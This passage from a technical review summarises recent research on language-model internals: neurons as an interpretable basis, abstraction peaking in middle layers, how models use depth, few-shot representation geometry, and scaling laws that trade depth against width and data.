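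*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires when the text calls for the name of the fourth Gospel's author, and also when it calls for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

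Shone and Dunlap translated a neuron's output into concepts using the *J-lens*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change in an intermediate vector affects the model's upcoming output, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some of these positions add a lot of noise. The lens detects concepts that the model is ready to put into words, so it may miss others.

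In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons matter at a time. They used a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons raised the model's error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

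Neurons may look less tidy in other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token. In each family of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
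|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. That is far more than the 7.8% Tigges and colleagues kept, although their figure excludes an expert that is always on.

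A model may have superposition in its residual stream and still have fairly clean neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this combination, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that researchers train to untangle neurons.

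These results are more encouraging for disentangling than the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues might suggest. The theorem does not rule out disentangling here, because language models have built-in biases and very varied training data. But a neuron with one describable function need not correspond to one factor of variation, and these studies did not test whether neurons with clearer functions let a model learn from fewer examples.

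### The most abstract layers are in the middle

An image classifier turns concrete pixels into an abstract label, but a language model starts with words and ends with a word, so its most abstract representations should probably lie between its first and last layers.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) tested this by using each layer's representation for 32 other tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by up to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. These results are roughly what one would expect if the last layers specialise in choosing the next word, though a representation that is useful for many tasks is not necessarily abstract.

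The prediction also takes shape gradually. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues translated each layer's vector into the word it would predict in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. In multiple-choice questions, the models usually ranked the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, near the top by the halfway point, and chose between them in later layers.

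Whether a category becomes easier to separate with depth depends on the model's task. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds* measured manifold capacity, the number of categories a linear readout can separate per unit, in BERT and similar models. BERT learns to fill in hidden words. The capacity for words, parts of speech and names rose through the layers at the positions of hidden words, but fell at the positions of visible words because the model already had those words and was adding information about their context. Even for hidden words, how deeply a word is nested in the grammar of its sentence became harder to decode from the model's layers.

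*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng et al., 2025) measured intrinsic dimension in five language models. It peaked around the middle layers and then fell. The layers at the peak were the first to contain a full linguistic analysis of the text and the first that were useful for other tasks. Representations in these layers also predicted those of other models. Models in which the high-dimensional phase began earlier were better at predicting text.

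This fits poorly with the idea that abstraction flattens the data into a few directions. As in vision networks, neither unfolding nor discarding irrelevant details explains the rise.

But a token's vector also describes the token's context. Before the first layer, the vector for "bank" may be the same in every text. Attention then adds information about who is speaking, what the sentence is about and whether a river is nearby. These can vary separately, so the intrinsic dimension rises. It falls again once the model discards what it doesn't need to predict the next word. On this interpretation, the middle layers could be both flat and high-dimensional, with many concepts that are each simple to read. More dimensions also help in Sorscher and colleagues' formula for learning from few examples. However, Cheng and colleagues' measurements don't show that the middle layers are flat, and estimates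 of high intrinsic dimensions are unreliable.

Skean and colleagues found that representations in many models are most compressed in the middle layers. This finding and the peak that Cheng and colleagues found can both hold, because they come from different measurements. Skean and colleagues measured how much the token vectors within a single text differ from one another, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared the last token across many texts. The tokens of one text can become more alike while different texts become more varied.

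### New steps or smaller ones

Bengio's argument also requires later layers to build on concepts that earlier layers computed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found little sign of this in the second half of the layers in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen models.

In one experiment, researchers skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B while it processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the model's computations for later tokens, while skipping one in the second half barely affected them, except for a few layers at the very top. The later layers still mattered for the current token, mostly by adjusting the probabilities of candidate words.

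A second experiment compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one and found that the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. They concluded that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. If it used its extra layers for new steps, one might instead expect its first 28 layers to match the small model's and the other 20 to be hard to predict from the small model. However, the large model is also much wider, and a good linear match shows that two layers contain similar information, not that they computed it in the same way.

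They also tested whether models use more layers for harder questions. For example, "Who is the spouse of the author of this book?" takes two steps, and the second can start only after the first has produced the author's name. They found no increase in the depth used for questions with more steps or for harder maths problems, although they tested only 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reached the same conclusion about difficulty. It also found that larger models effectively use roughly the same share of their layers as smaller ones, and that training models to reason at length does not raise that share.

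*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found partial exceptions with a more controlled task. Each story described a chain of two to ten family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model had to name the relation between the people at the two ends. In some of the larger models, the right answer started to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Models also generally used more layers to combine information from different parts of longer stories. Both effects were clearest in models trained further on this task at the expense of their general language ability.

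Csordás and colleagues had also found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps of a calculation. So transformers can learn to build one result on another within a single pass through the layers, but ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage this. Transformers can also write out intermediate results, which then go back in at the first layer. This *chain of thought* lets a model take more steps than it has layers.

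*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model could use depth. Its layers could compose concepts, follow a smooth path in small steps, or make similar corrections whose differing errors average out. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers changed 99.6% of token vectors by similarly small amounts. Deeper models made smaller changes per layer, and successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions. These results best fit the third possibility. If n layers make independent errors of the same size, the mean squared error of their average is 1/n of each layer's, which could explain why part of the models' error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth.

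The first and last layers, unlike the others, turned the vectors by almost 90 degrees in models of every depth, which is compatible with composition. A model that needs only a few levels of abstraction can also spread each one over many layers. But the evidence counts against the stronger idea that each additional layer adds a more abstract level.

### A few examples after trillions of tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Someone who wants the model to sort sentences by emotion can put ten labelled sentences in the prompt, perhaps 200 tokens in all, without changing the model's weights. The task takes very little data, but pretraining took about 75 billion times as much. In Baxter's terms, pretraining used 15 million tokens per task if the model is used for a million tasks, and 15,000 if it is used for a billion.

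The ten examples may not teach the model a new concept. Kirsanov and colleagues asked models to classify sentences as joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. A plain instruction worked better than five or fewer labelled examples, but more than five examples worked better than the instruction. When the researchers replaced the names of the emotions with letters, the models needed more examples. When the researchers consistently swapped the names, so that joyful sentences had the label "Anger", the models failed to learn the new meanings. The models seem to rely at least partly on what they had already learned about the words "joy" and "anger".

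The prompts also changed the geometry of the representations. From the early and middle layers onwards, examples made the emotions easier to separate, mainly by reducing the number of directions in which each emotion varied and changing the emotions' positions relative to one another. These changes were similar with correct, swapped and letter labels, so they came mostly from the typical sentences in the examples rather than from the labels. An instruction had no such effect on the sentences' own tokens, but it made the emotions easier to separate at the last token, where the model gives its answer.

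Even a couple of examples increased manifold capacity at the last token more than the instruction did, although the instruction led to better answers. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which sentences were in the prompt, but capacity hardly changed, so the emotions were about equally separable whether accuracy was high or low. The model's readout often failed to use this separability. Low accuracy with few examples therefore does not necessarily mean the representation is poor.

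### Depth compared with width and data

Larger language models are usually both deeper and wider. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of width 4,096, and the 70B version has 80 layers of width 8,192. With a similar number of training tokens, the larger model takes about nine times as much computation to train. So if it needs fewer examples in a prompt, depth is only one possible reason. Across 132 models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth still predicted performance after controlling for other aspects of scale, but these models also differed in their data and design.

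Liu and colleagues estimated the contributions separately by fitting a formula to about 200 training runs:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_m}{m^{0.98}} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell^{1.2}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{0.30}}.$$

Here L is the error in predicting text, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and D is the number of training tokens. $L_0$ and the c's are constants. The exponent for depth is uncertain by about 0.3. Halving the depth term takes 1.8 times as many layers, and halving the data term takes ten times as many tokens.

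The formula implies that extra depth can replace some data. Suppose a model's loss may exceed $L_0$ by 0.3, and that the width term is negligible. If the depth term is 0.1, the data term can be at most 0.2. Adding enough layers to cut the depth term to 0.05 would allow a data term of 0.25, which requires about half as many tokens. But extra width could save data in the same way. In the formula, depth does not make the data term fall faster, as it would if deeper models learned more efficiently from each example. Liu and colleagues assumed this form instead of testing it against alternatives, so the fit is only weak evidence against such an effect.

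With a fixed number of parameters, adding layers also makes each one narrower. A model with 10 layers of width 8,192 and one with 40 layers of width 4,096 both have about 8 billion parameters. If the exponents for width and depth are both 1, as Liu and colleagues' results roughly suggest, the best depth grows in proportion to the width. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) proposes a much tighter limit, proportional to the width to the power 0.44, beyond which more layers make a model worse. Doubling the width would then raise the greatest useful depth by only 36%. By this estimate, GPT-3, which has 96 layers, and other large models may be 3.6 to 4.9 times too deep, but this figure extrapolates well beyond the models analyzed, which had at most about 7 billion parameters.

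In *The Impact of Depth and Width on Transformer Language Model Generalization*, Petty and colleagues (2023) trained models with 41, 134 or 374 million parameters, making some deeper and narrower than others of the same size. After further training on tasks that require combining familiar words in new ways, the deeper models generalised better, but the benefit of additional layers diminished rapidly. Better prediction of ordinary text did not fully explain the deeper models' advantage, so depth seems to help with combining concepts in particular. Csordás and colleagues cite the study as finding that depth does not help this kind of generalisation, which is too strong. Petty and colleagues did not measure how much more text a shallower model would have needed to catch up.
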